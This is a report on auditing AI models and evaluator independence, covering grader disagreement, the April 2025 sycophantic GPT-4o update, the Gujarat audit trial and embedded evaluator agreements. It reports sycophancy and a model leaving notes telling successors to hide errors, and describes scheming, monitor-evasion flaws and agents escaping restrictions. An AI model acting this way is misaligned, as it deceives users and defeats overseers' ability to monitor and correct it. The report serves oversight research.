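Sometimes a model fails because the standard demands incompatible things. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for such cases. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of more than 3,000 values and had AI models write requests that set the values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user wants a paragraph promising the board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. The researchers sent the requests to twelve models and scored how far each reply favoured either value. The models differed substantially in more than 70,000 cases.

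They then checked the replies of five OpenAI models against the Model Spec, using a majority vote of three AI graders. All five models violated the spec in 9.7% of the cases where they disagreed most, compared with 0.7% of the cases where they largely agreed.

If five models from one company give quite different replies and all of them violate the company's standard, perhaps no reply could satisfy it. Zhang and colleagues found cases in which helping broke a safety rule and refusing broke the rule to assume that users have good intentions. But the models could also share a flaw, so someone has to read the clauses before concluding that the standard is at fault.

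A clause can also be clear but badly written. Under one clause on preventing imminent harm, OpenAI's models should give only generic advice and disclaim expertise. Ahmed and colleagues found that graders marked several models as non-compliant for explaining how to perform CPR in an emergency. Those explanations violated the clause as worded, but they might have saved a life. An auditor should report the breach and recommend a new version of the clause.

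The three graders in the stress test often disagreed. Across 5,000 replies, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as problematic, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3, an OpenAI model, 35.5%. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.42, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. In one case, a parent wanted a science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. The o3 grader accepted the reply because the curriculum contained nothing false, but Claude judged that leaving out established theories violated the rule on factual accuracy.

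*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) argues that disagreement among graders measures how much the written text leaves open, and doesn't show that any grader is wrong. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) cites a finding that different ways of applying one constitution agreed only 73% of the time. An auditor can give the standard's writers a list of the cases on which graders split, so that the writers can settle those cases in the next version. The auditor should count them separately in the current audit.

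Graders may also interpret a rule differently when it is given to them with many others. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) gave six AI graders 500 conversations and a simplified set of 57 rules from the Model Spec. In one conversation, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a ten-year-old. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule against giving regulated advice, but none when given all 57 rules.

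The graders' verdicts on a whole set of rules conflicted with their rule-by-rule verdicts in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations when the set had two rules, and in 40% to 80% when it had 57. They were almost always more lenient when they saw the full set. This leniency may sometimes be right, since one rule can contain an exception to another. But it makes scores from *SpecEval*, whose graders saw one statement at a time, hard to compare with scores from the stress test, whose graders saw the entire Model Spec. The auditor should choose one method and include it in the file it commits to before testing.

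### Graders that share a model's faults

Critics of AI graders object that a grader may approve the mistakes it would make itself. If a chatbot refers a user in France to an American crisis line and the grader also treats that line as suitable, the audit will count the reply as a success. This objection applies to OpenAI's suite, because GPT-5 Thinking was both the grader and the highest scorer, ahead of a newer model. Readers cannot tell from the score alone whether the model deserved it or benefited from grading its own replies.

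*SpecEval* provides some evidence against simple favouritism, because average scores from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google graders were close to the scores from each company's own grader. This doesn't rule out a fault common to all three. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) recommends graders from different companies, because models from the same family share biases and their agreement does not show that a text is clear. In *CrossAudit* (2026), an AI auditor from the GPT family reported 113 findings and one from the Claude family reported 63, using the same rulebook. Each ran only once, so the difference might come from chance or the instructions rather than the model family.

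Human labels provide a better test. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) predicted that its AI grader would agree with people on at least 90% of replies, with a kappa of at least 0.8. The researchers then labelled 1,200 replies without knowing the grader's verdicts. Agreement was 88%, close to the prediction, but kappa was only 0.52. Overall agreement can look high when most replies belong to one category, because a grader that nearly always gives the common answer will usually be right. A grader that is wrong 12% of the time would also be useless by itself for enforcing a 2% limit.

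AI graders can be too harsh as well as too lenient. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), human reviewers checked ten outputs that GPT-5-Pro had marked as failing to follow instructions and found that all ten had followed them. The sample is tiny, but it shows why an auditor shouldn't assume that an AI grader always favours other AI models.

The critics are right about graders that nobody has checked against human labels. Even after such a check, the measured error rate may not hold for the next model, particularly if its developer trained it to score well with the same grader, so people need to label some of the new model's replies. This is manageable for the crisis-line rule, because a program can search for approved telephone numbers and people can read the doubtful cases. The objection is much stronger for clauses about warmth or respect, because people also disagree about these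 and their labels give no firm standard for correcting the grader.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

A product's behavior can drift from its standard even if the standard doesn't change. Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found that performance on some tasks had changed substantially under the same product names. In 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, made it clearly deviate from a published rule.

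The version of OpenAI's Model Spec dated 11 April 2025 included a clause on avoiding sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. Two weeks later, OpenAI released a model update that violated this clause. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's first statement on the episode, in a copy kept by Longterm Wiki, links to the clause.

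OpenAI had started to reward the model for replies that users marked with a thumbs-up, and users tend to approve of replies that agree with them. It had also made changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but in its early assessment, the company believed that together they had weakened the main training signal that kept sycophancy in check.

OpenAI's automated tests of the new model looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had already published some results on adherence to the Model Spec, but its launch checks didn't include a test for sycophancy. It decided to trust the users' favourable reactions over the testers' doubts.

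OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports of excessive flattery and growing concern among users, AI experts and former executives. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier model, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

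Nobody can quantify this deviation the way they can a breach of the crisis-line rule, because the clause set no permitted rate and OpenAI had not been measuring deviations from it before launch. Regular measurement would have provided a baseline, though comparing two periods takes more data than comparing one period with a fixed limit. If the invented chatbot failed in 20 of 1,000 sampled conversations in March and 35 of 1,000 in April, April's figure would be 3.4 standard errors above the limit but only about 2.1 above March's, because March's figure is also uncertain.

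Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when user ratings were good. It also promised to announce even subtle updates, explain their known limitations and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch.

Chan proposes, more generally, that a developer report a test result for every behaviour in its standard or explain why it has none. Before the April 2025 update was released, such a report would have shown that the developer had no test result for the clause on sycophancy. Chan also warns that developers under pressure to report good results may make their clauses vaguer or leave out the difficult ones.

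## The case for separating the auditor from the seller

Grading a chatbot involves many small decisions, such as whether a message counts as a statement of intent or whether a borderline reply meets the rule. Anyone who profits from the product has a reason to make those decisions in its favour. They can do this without lying, and they may not notice the bias.

Suppose a grader reads 1,000 of the invented chatbot's crisis conversations and finds 15 clear failures and 10 doubtful replies, such as one that gave a crisis service's website but no telephone number. Version 1.2 permits 20 failures, so the chatbot passes if the grader counts four of the doubtful replies as failures, for a total of 19, but fails if the grader counts six, for a total of 21. A grader whose bonus depends on the launch could defend either count in good faith. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of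 Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites earlier research suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when deeply involved in a client's interests.

A company can also get a lenient grade from unbiased auditors if it can choose among them. Suppose five honest auditors would count 17, 19, 21, 23 and 25 failures in the same conversations because they treat doubtful replies differently. Their average is 21, a narrow fail. A company that knows their habits will hire the auditor who would count 17, and it will pass. If every company does this, strict auditors lose clients to lenient ones, even though nobody has falsified anything.

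### Four roles

Somebody has to do the research behind a safety standard and write it, somebody has to develop the product, somebody has to grade it and somebody has to sell it. Some of these roles combine badly:

| One organisation does both | What can go wrong | How much it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Grading and selling | A bad grade costs the grader money | Most of all |
| Grading and developing | Developers overlook their own mistakes, or train the model on the test | A lot for the final verdict, little for early testing |
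| Writing the standard and selling | The rule gets easier when the product fails it | A lot, unless outsiders set a minimum |
| Writing the standard and developing | The rule requires only what the model already does | Somewhat, though developers know what is feasible |
| Writing the standard and grading | The grader reads an unclear clause as its writers meant it and misses the gap | Somewhat |
| Developing and selling | A launch date cuts testing short | A lot, but almost every company does both |

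Nobody expects AI companies to stop selling what they develop, so the practical proposal is to have someone else do the grading and to give outsiders a say over the standard. OpenAI had all four roles when it released the sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025. It had to weigh some testers' doubts against users' favourable reactions while standing to gain from the launch. There is no sign that it acted dishonestly, but a grader without a stake in the launch might have given the doubts more weight.

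### From a separate team to an unrelated firm

The mildest form of separation is a distinct team inside the company. It can see everything and can judge better than colleagues who deal with customers. Duflo and colleagues mention a study by Griffin and Tang of two teams at one credit rating agency that both assessed complex bundles of debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented team, and the gap predicted later downgrades. But the chief executive still controls an internal team's budget and promotions, and the team's accuracy is of little use to outsiders if someone else decides what to publish.

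A committee of the company's board can overrule the chief executive, but directors have a duty to the company, meet only occasionally, and depend on its staff for information. A board committee is therefore better suited to hiring an auditor and receiving the report than to doing the audit. Companies listed on US stock exchanges already have their outside accountants report to such a committee.

A nonprofit research body set up beside the company has no owners who expect a profit, but it can still have a financial stake in how it grades the product. If its endowment consists of $10 billion in the company's shares, and an unfavorable audit would cut the share price by 5%, publishing that audit would cost the nonprofit $500 million.

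An unrelated auditor avoids these problems but may still want the company's business next year.

### Testing one real arrangement

Readers can learn little from what an organisation calls its auditor, so they need to ask about particular ties between the two. An agreement that Anthropic announced on 18 September 2026 is a good test case. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the consulting firm Accenture will provide embedded evaluators, who are outside auditors working inside Anthropic's offices and systems. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes attacking models to find weaknesses and testing their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluations.

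| Test | Question | Accenture and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Does either own part of the other, or do the evaluators hold the seller's shares? | They are separate companies, but the evaluators' own shareholdings also matter |
| Funding | Who pays, and can the result affect the payment? | Anthropic pays directly |
| Other business | Could a bad report endanger other contracts? | Yes, Accenture has a large business built on Anthropic's products |
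| Shared staff and directors | Does anyone have a job with both? | Accenture supplies the evaluators, but they work at Anthropic with access like an employee's |
| Publication | Can the seller block the report? | Anthropic says no standards exist for how embedded evaluators should report |
| Dismissal | Can the seller replace an auditor it dislikes? | Anthropic may bring in other evaluators, and it controls the funding |
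| Later employment | Can an evaluator go straight to a job with the seller? | Readers would need to see the contract, and Anthropic says many details are still open |

Accenture's other business is the clearest problem. In December 2025, Anthropic announced that the two companies were forming an Accenture Anthropic Business Group and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude (Anthropic, 2025). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that no customer has a larger deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, than Accenture. If Accenture's evaluators reported that Claude was unsafe, they would be warning clients about a product that their own colleagues install.

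On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what makes an embedded evaluator independent. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* lists their minimum conditions: leading AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, the evaluator "should not have other significant commercial business with them", and no payment or other reward should depend on its findings. Accenture doesn't meet the condition about other business. It could meet the one about payment, since Anthropic can pay a fixed fee whatever the evaluators find. But the prospect of renewal is also a reward, even if the contract doesn't mention it.

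Accenture has a similar partnership with OpenAI (Constellation Research, *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale*, 2025), so it doesn't depend on Anthropic alone. That should reduce any favouritism between the two developers, though Accenture would still gain from public confidence in AI products generally. Accenture is also big enough to survive losing the contract, but the career of the partner in charge of the Anthropic account may depend on keeping that client happy.

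Anthropic says it is paying Accenture because the work is important and urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* adds that Anthropic had already proposed such funding in June, and that Accenture is free to work for other developers. Waiting for that funding would have delayed the work, so the arrangement is defensible as a start, but it would be easier to defend if the firm didn't sell Anthropic's products.

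### The Gujarat trial

Auditors plausibly go easy on clients who pay them, but the size of this bias is hard to measure because someone has to find out the truth independently. Duflo and colleagues measured it in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, many of the more polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly audit by a private firm that they choose and pay.

The rules limited an audit firm to three years in a row at the same plant, required its teams to get a new certificate every two years, and let the regulator strike off a firm for filing inaccurate reports. Even so, auditors and plants told the researchers that a plant could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, less than it would have cost to take the measurements.

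Working with the state regulator, the researchers took 473 plants around two large cities and randomly selected about half for a reformed system, which ran for the audit years 2009 and 2010. It had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that one.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, about $900. Plants in the usual system reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average.
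3. Engineering colleges re-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed the same.

Towards the end, the colleges also re-checked plants in the usual system without warning. Auditors there had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in boiler smoke. The colleges found that 59% were over it. The auditors' false readings clustered just below the limit, probably because a narrow pass attracts less attention than a very low reading.

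| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Audits that put particulates at 75% to 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Re-checks that put particulates in that range | 19% | 14% |
| False reports of compliance, all pollutants | About 29% of readings | About 5% of readings |

The reform therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Better auditors don't explain the difference, since some firms worked in both systems at the same time and reported more violations in the reformed one. Higher fees don't explain it either, since the average fee rose by only 21,000 rupees, while the researchers estimate that doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more.

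The plants in the reformed system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary). Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for extreme violations. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300.

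### Would the same reform work for AI?

Duflo and colleagues believe that third-party auditors in any industry have poor incentives to tell the truth, but they warn that their results on the remedy may not apply to other industries.

The trial tested all four parts together, so it can't show whether central payment would work alone. Without random assignment, plants could still have looked for a lenient auditor, and without re-checks, auditors could have kept the higher fee and taken a bribe as well. When auditors began receiving a bonus for accuracy in the second year, the pollution they reported rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to that reported at the other plants. This suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, but the researchers had not randomised it. An AI company that paid into a common fund but chose its own auditor would be adopting a version of the reform that the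 trial did not test.

Some AI claims would be easier to re-check than factory smoke, which changes from day to day. A second auditor can read the same conversations as the first and use a tamper-evident log to confirm that nobody has altered them. Suppose the chatbot failed in 35 of 1,000 conversations and a lenient auditor passed 15 of those failures. A second auditor who re-read 200 of the 1,000 at random would have about a 97% chance of seeing at least one of the 15. One disagreement over a doubtful reply would not prove bias, but re-checking would soon expose a first auditor whose errors nearly always favoured the company.

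Capability claims are harder to re-check. Two skilled teams may spend weeks trying to get a model to carry out a cyberattack and reach different results because one of them had a better idea. An auditor paid for "accuracy" would then be paid for agreeing with the team that re-checked its work, which might be wrong.

Random assignment also needs enough capable auditors. In the trial's first year, 42 firms audited the plants, and each visit took about a day. Few organisations can examine a leading AI model, and each has to learn how the developer works. For situations like this, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for longer than a year. A developer would then have an auditor that it didn't choose and couldn't dismiss, and that had time to understand its systems.

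The reform may also help AI companies less than it helped in the trial. Gujarat's usual system was so corrupt that almost any serious change would have helped, whereas there is no comparable evidence that AI evaluators routinely invent their results. The plants cleaned up because the regulator could close them. If no one acts when a chatbot fails an audit, honest auditing will make the reports accurate but won't make the chatbot safer.

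### Enron's auditor and the rating agencies

Arthur Andersen audited the American energy company Enron and also earned millions of dollars from it in consulting fees. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, write that when signs of fraud appeared, Andersen ignored them to avoid upsetting a valuable client. Enron's collapse destroyed thousands of jobs and pensions. Andersen's need to protect its famous name didn't prevent this failure, though one scandal can't show how often consulting work corrupts an audit.

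Credit rating agencies provide a more systematic comparison. They grade how likely borrowers are to repay, and before the 2008 financial crisis they earned most of their income from the borrowers they graded. Duflo and colleagues describe a study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake. Any other differences between the agencies wouldn't easily explain this pattern.

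Lawmakers and prosecutors responded to both scandals with partial reforms. After Enron, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a body to oversee the auditors of public companies, and new rules limited the other services that auditors could sell to their clients. Three former heads of the US financial regulator testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't require it. In 2008, New York's attorney general got the rating agencies to agree to charge upfront, so that a borrower couldn't withhold the fee after an unwelcome rating. Clients still chose and paid their auditors and rating agencies, and in 2013 Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no enacted reform, in any industry, that had fundamentally changed this arrangement.

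The rules adopted after Enron bar an accounting firm from auditing a client's books while doing the kind of consulting business with that client that Accenture does with Anthropic. No equivalent rule applies to AI evaluators.

### How AI auditors get their money

Some evaluators refuse payment from the companies they examine. METR, a nonprofit that tests what advanced AI systems can do and whether their developers could lose control of them, gets most of its funding from donations. The supporters it named in 2026 include The Audacious Project, The Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the British government's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. It has not taken money from AI companies, and it turns down donations from employees of the leading ones. It promises to disclose in its reports any conflict of interest it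 can't remove.

METR does accept large amounts of free credit for using the companies' models, which it spends on evaluations, research and engineering. Testing a leading model can require enormous amounts of computing, so refusing the credits would mean raising far more money or testing less. The credits are not a fee, and METR can't distribute them as profit. But a company could stop supplying them after a harsh report. It would help if developers had to give every qualified auditor credits on the same terms, whatever the auditor had published.

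In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR researchers laptops, office space and access to its internal systems, and waived its right to block their reports, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The Straits Times reports that critics still question METR's independence, including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, who points to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. It therefore does much better than Accenture on funding and other business, but no funding rule can remove the influence of friendships and shared opinions.

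Donors can lose interest, and Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropy too small and unpredictable to support a whole industry of assessors. They propose that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund, perhaps 0.05% of what each invests in developing general-purpose AI. For a company investing $19 billion to $100 billion, that would be about $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and use it to pay assessors chosen by the nonprofit. Assessors would have a protected way to report interference and would move to another company after a set period.

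The amounts look modest beside Anthropic's agreement, in which its share of at least $1 billion over five years averages at least $200 million a year. That is four times the top of Koivula and Tlaie's range, although it pays for building capacity as well as for audits. A more serious weakness is that the fund would be voluntary, so a company that dislikes its assessor could stop paying. Koivula and Tlaie propose that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, set up the fund and provide the first money. That would get it started quickly, but a legal duty to contribute would make it much harder for a developer to punish an assessor by withdrawing its money.

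Central payment also doesn't deal with assessors' personal finances. Many people qualified to assess AI models have worked for the developers, and may own shares they can't sell for years. An assessor with $2 million in a developer's shares would lose $200,000 if a critical report cut the share price by 10%, possibly more than a year's bonus for accuracy. Koivula and Tlaie also warn about assessors who later take jobs at companies they have assessed. A cooling-off rule addresses this by making them wait, perhaps a year or two, before joining.

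The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) promotes audits but does not sell them. Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, founded the nonprofit, which published his and his colleagues' 2026 proposal for audits. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reported that, at launch, AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for a staff of 14. AVERI has no auditing clients to lose by calling for stricter audits.

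AVERI has accepted donations from employees of leading AI companies, which METR would refuse, and from the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that may benefit if audits become common. AVERI doesn't grade anyone, so these ties matter less than they would for a body that does. They would become more important if governments or insurers adopted AVERI's ideas as the official standard, because its donors would then have an interest in how demanding that standard was.

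### What separation costs

The main argument against separation is that a model's developers know it best. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), most expertise on the safety of the leading models is inside the companies that develop them. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, says that developers' arguments for the safety of their models increasingly depend on details of how they trained the model and designed its safeguards. An outsider who doesn't understand those details may miss a real danger or raise a false alarm. Barnes concludes that METR has to compete with the developers for staff.

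The strength of this argument depends on the claim being checked. Clinicians and statisticians can judge whether a chatbot referred a user to a crisis line without knowing how the chatbot was trained. Judging whether a model is hiding its abilities may take someone who has trained similar models, and most such people have worked for a developer.

However, developers can share their knowledge without judging the results. A company's own accountants prepare its books and explain them to the outside auditor, who then decides whether they are accurate. Similarly, a developer's engineers could show the auditor how to get the best performance out of a model, comment on a draft report and publish a reply if they disagree. They could also write some of the tests. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* compares four arrangements for developing tests and offers nine criteria for choosing among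 them: by government alone, by government with contractors, by outside groups with grants, and by the AI companies. A company may be the right one to write a highly technical test, as long as someone else checks the test and decides whether the model passed.

The objection that everyone in such a small field knows everyone else is harder to answer. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before founding METR, and that METR has struggled to hire enough researchers. Brundage spent seven years at OpenAI. Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, has given money to both METR and AVERI. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, an essay by a critic of the whole approach, argues that evaluation organisations are not independent of AI companies, though they claim to be,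 and that their work shifts the burden of proof away from the companies.

The critic is right that these ties exist, but some are more harmful than others. Former employees of a developer bring useful knowledge and have little reason to flatter it once they have sold their shares. The greater risk is an auditor who hopes to work for the developer next year, because that person has a strong reason to flatter it and may know nothing useful. It makes sense to let former employees audit a developer if they disclose their past work there and hold no shares, and to be much stricter about auditors who later take jobs with a developer they audited.

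A cooling-off rule can do harm if it is too broad. A young researcher choosing between METR and a developer might avoid METR if two years there meant a two-year ban from every leading AI company, since those companies offer many of the jobs in the field. A ban limited to the companies the researcher had personally audited would remove most of the temptation to go easy on a possible future employer, while deterring fewer people from becoming auditors.

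Separation also doesn't remove bias toward overstating danger. An auditor that relies on donors who fear an AI catastrophe may feel pressure to find danger, since a harsh report may attract more donations than a dull one. The Gujarat trial offers little guidance on this, because auditors there reported too little pollution. AI auditors who exaggerate a danger should have to answer for it when a second team examines the same evidence.

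## The case for auditors inside the company

Suppose the invented chatbot's auditor has no ties to the company. It takes no fee, sells the company nothing and employs nobody who owns shares in the company, but it has only an ordinary user's account. It can send the chatbot messages about suicide and count how many replies include a crisis line. Unless the company chooses to tell it, the auditor can't find out whether the chatbot was trained on similar test messages, whether staff use a stronger version with the self-harm filter switched off, or whether an engineer objected to the launch.

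People who put access first think an auditor's independence is useless without it, so they want auditors to work in the developer's offices with roughly an employee's view of its systems. In September 2026, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, both promised to accept embedded evaluators of this kind. The agreements that followed differ widely in what evaluators may see and publish.

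### What the finished product cannot reveal

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only a model's final checkpoint, its state at the end of training, shortly before release. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late, because a model may do serious damage while the developer is still using it internally, for instance by tampering with its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which evaluators can't examine by prompting a model. A model may also behave better than usual when it recognises a test.

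Apollo adds that the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development than the final checkpoint, so testing that checkpoint could not have caught it. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4. Those tests give evaluators more time with a model, but they don't show how the company supervises it.

Apollo's main concern is scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence if it is to continue safely. An auditor would need inside evidence for each:

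| Claim | Evidence an auditor would need |
|---|---|
| Training gave the model no incentive to subvert its developer's controls | Training data, and records of which behaviour earned a reward |
| Strong tests reveal no tendency to subvert them | Unreleased versions of the model, and the company's own test results |
| The model never attempted subversion during internal use | Logs of what the model did for the company's staff |
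| The company would detect the reasoning behind an attempt | The model's raw written reasoning, and the monitoring system |

OpenAI has published an example of what training records can reveal. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions that advised future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Someone who tested only the finished product would probably never have seen those instructions. OpenAI deserves credit for finding and disclosing the problem itself, but outsiders could not check whether it had disclosed every problem of this kind.

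The argument for access is weaker for claims about everyday behaviour. An auditor with a complete, tamper-evident log of the chatbot's conversations can measure the crisis-line rate without visiting the company.

### Four levels of assurance

An auditor's access can range from a few extra test accounts to the right to read nearly every file. To make these differences clear, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026. At each higher level, the auditor examines more of the company and relies less on its claims.

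| Level | Access and reliance on the company | What the auditor can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides | Mainly whether a particular system has certain properties | The peak of current practice, and the proposed baseline for all leading systems |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and less reliance on the company's statements | Something about risks across the company, as well as particular systems | The near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
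| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still, across the company's systems and processes | More about the full range of risks, with greater confidence | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to test whether the company is deceiving the auditor | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

The relevant material includes the model's internal workings, training processes, governance records, how the company uses its computing power, and interviews with staff. A company can protect its most sensitive secrets by showing them to only part of the audit team, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Brundage and colleagues also suggest having an AI system summarise material that is too sensitive to share. The auditor would have to trust the summary, so this works better for background information than for evidence the verdict depends on.

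How long the auditor stays also matters. The proposal calls for periodic deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance, and extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents. Automated checks would run continuously on things that change quickly, such as a model's settings. A conclusion would lapse as soon as an important assumption behind it stopped being true. Six weeks on site might be enough for one deep review, but the evaluators would have left before the next incident.

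AAL-4 is demanding because an auditor would have to know that the company had not prepared misleading records for the visit. Tamper-evident logs and attestations would help, but they would cover only what the company had recorded.

### How evaluators gained the right to disagree in public

Evaluators had seen confidential material before any company let them work on site. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote each company a private report, and the company approved which non-public information METR could disclose in the public one. A company could therefore keep an awkward fact out of the public report, whether or not any did.

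That summer, METR and another safety nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher into OpenAI to examine the system that monitors its AI agents. According to the Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two could use internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff from 21 July to 11 August. They had escorts on site, and the devices OpenAI gave them never left the premises.

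They found several new vulnerabilities. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, and another could have let OpenAI's Codex agents escape security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions. OpenAI told them it had since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

The exercise is good evidence for giving outside evaluators access, since two of them found in three weeks what OpenAI's own staff had apparently missed. The publication of the findings is less encouraging, because OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so.

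CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that in October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking considerable control over what outside reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. Their concern had some basis, because METR works with both companies, and a detail that explains why a model is dangerous may also help a competitor build one. On 14 October, METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day.

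### METR at Anthropic

The six METR researchers at Anthropic have roughly the same internal access as the company's own risk assessment teams. According to UA.News, Anthropic also encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on alignment (making models act as their developers intend). METR can assess Anthropic's practices and incidents as well as its models. This looks like an attempt at AAL-2 as Brundage and colleagues describe it.

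CNA reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture remain off limits. The first two exclusions are easy to defend. Excluding the architecture could matter more, because a change to it might let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, and an evaluator who relies on reading that reasoning would want to know about the change.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories, which largely match the material that is off limits. METR may publicly describe the kind of information removed and say whether it considers the removal justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the information.

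In an earlier review of Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk of Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the unredacted version and assessed the company's redactions against four criteria. Readers of such a review can't see the missing passages, but they learn whether someone who has seen them thinks the company cut too much.

Only METR has these terms. Anthropic is developing three tiers of outside evaluators:

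- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. One of them, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
- Those in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public.
- The third tier adds access like an employee's. METR was its only member when Anthropic announced the scheme.

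An evaluator who needs permission to publish is much like the hypothetical auditor whose contract let the company suppress a result of 91%. Anthropic's first tier may still improve its own work, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the review. Until then, outsiders should treat a favourable first-tier report with caution.

### OpenAI's four agreements

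On 16 November, OpenAI published its agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares them with METR's agreement at Anthropic. A dash marks a term that remains unclear.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models subvert their developer's controls | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Misaligned behaviour in one training run, and probably a test of monitoring | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
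| People and time | Six people | Six people for four months | – | – | Six weeks from early December |
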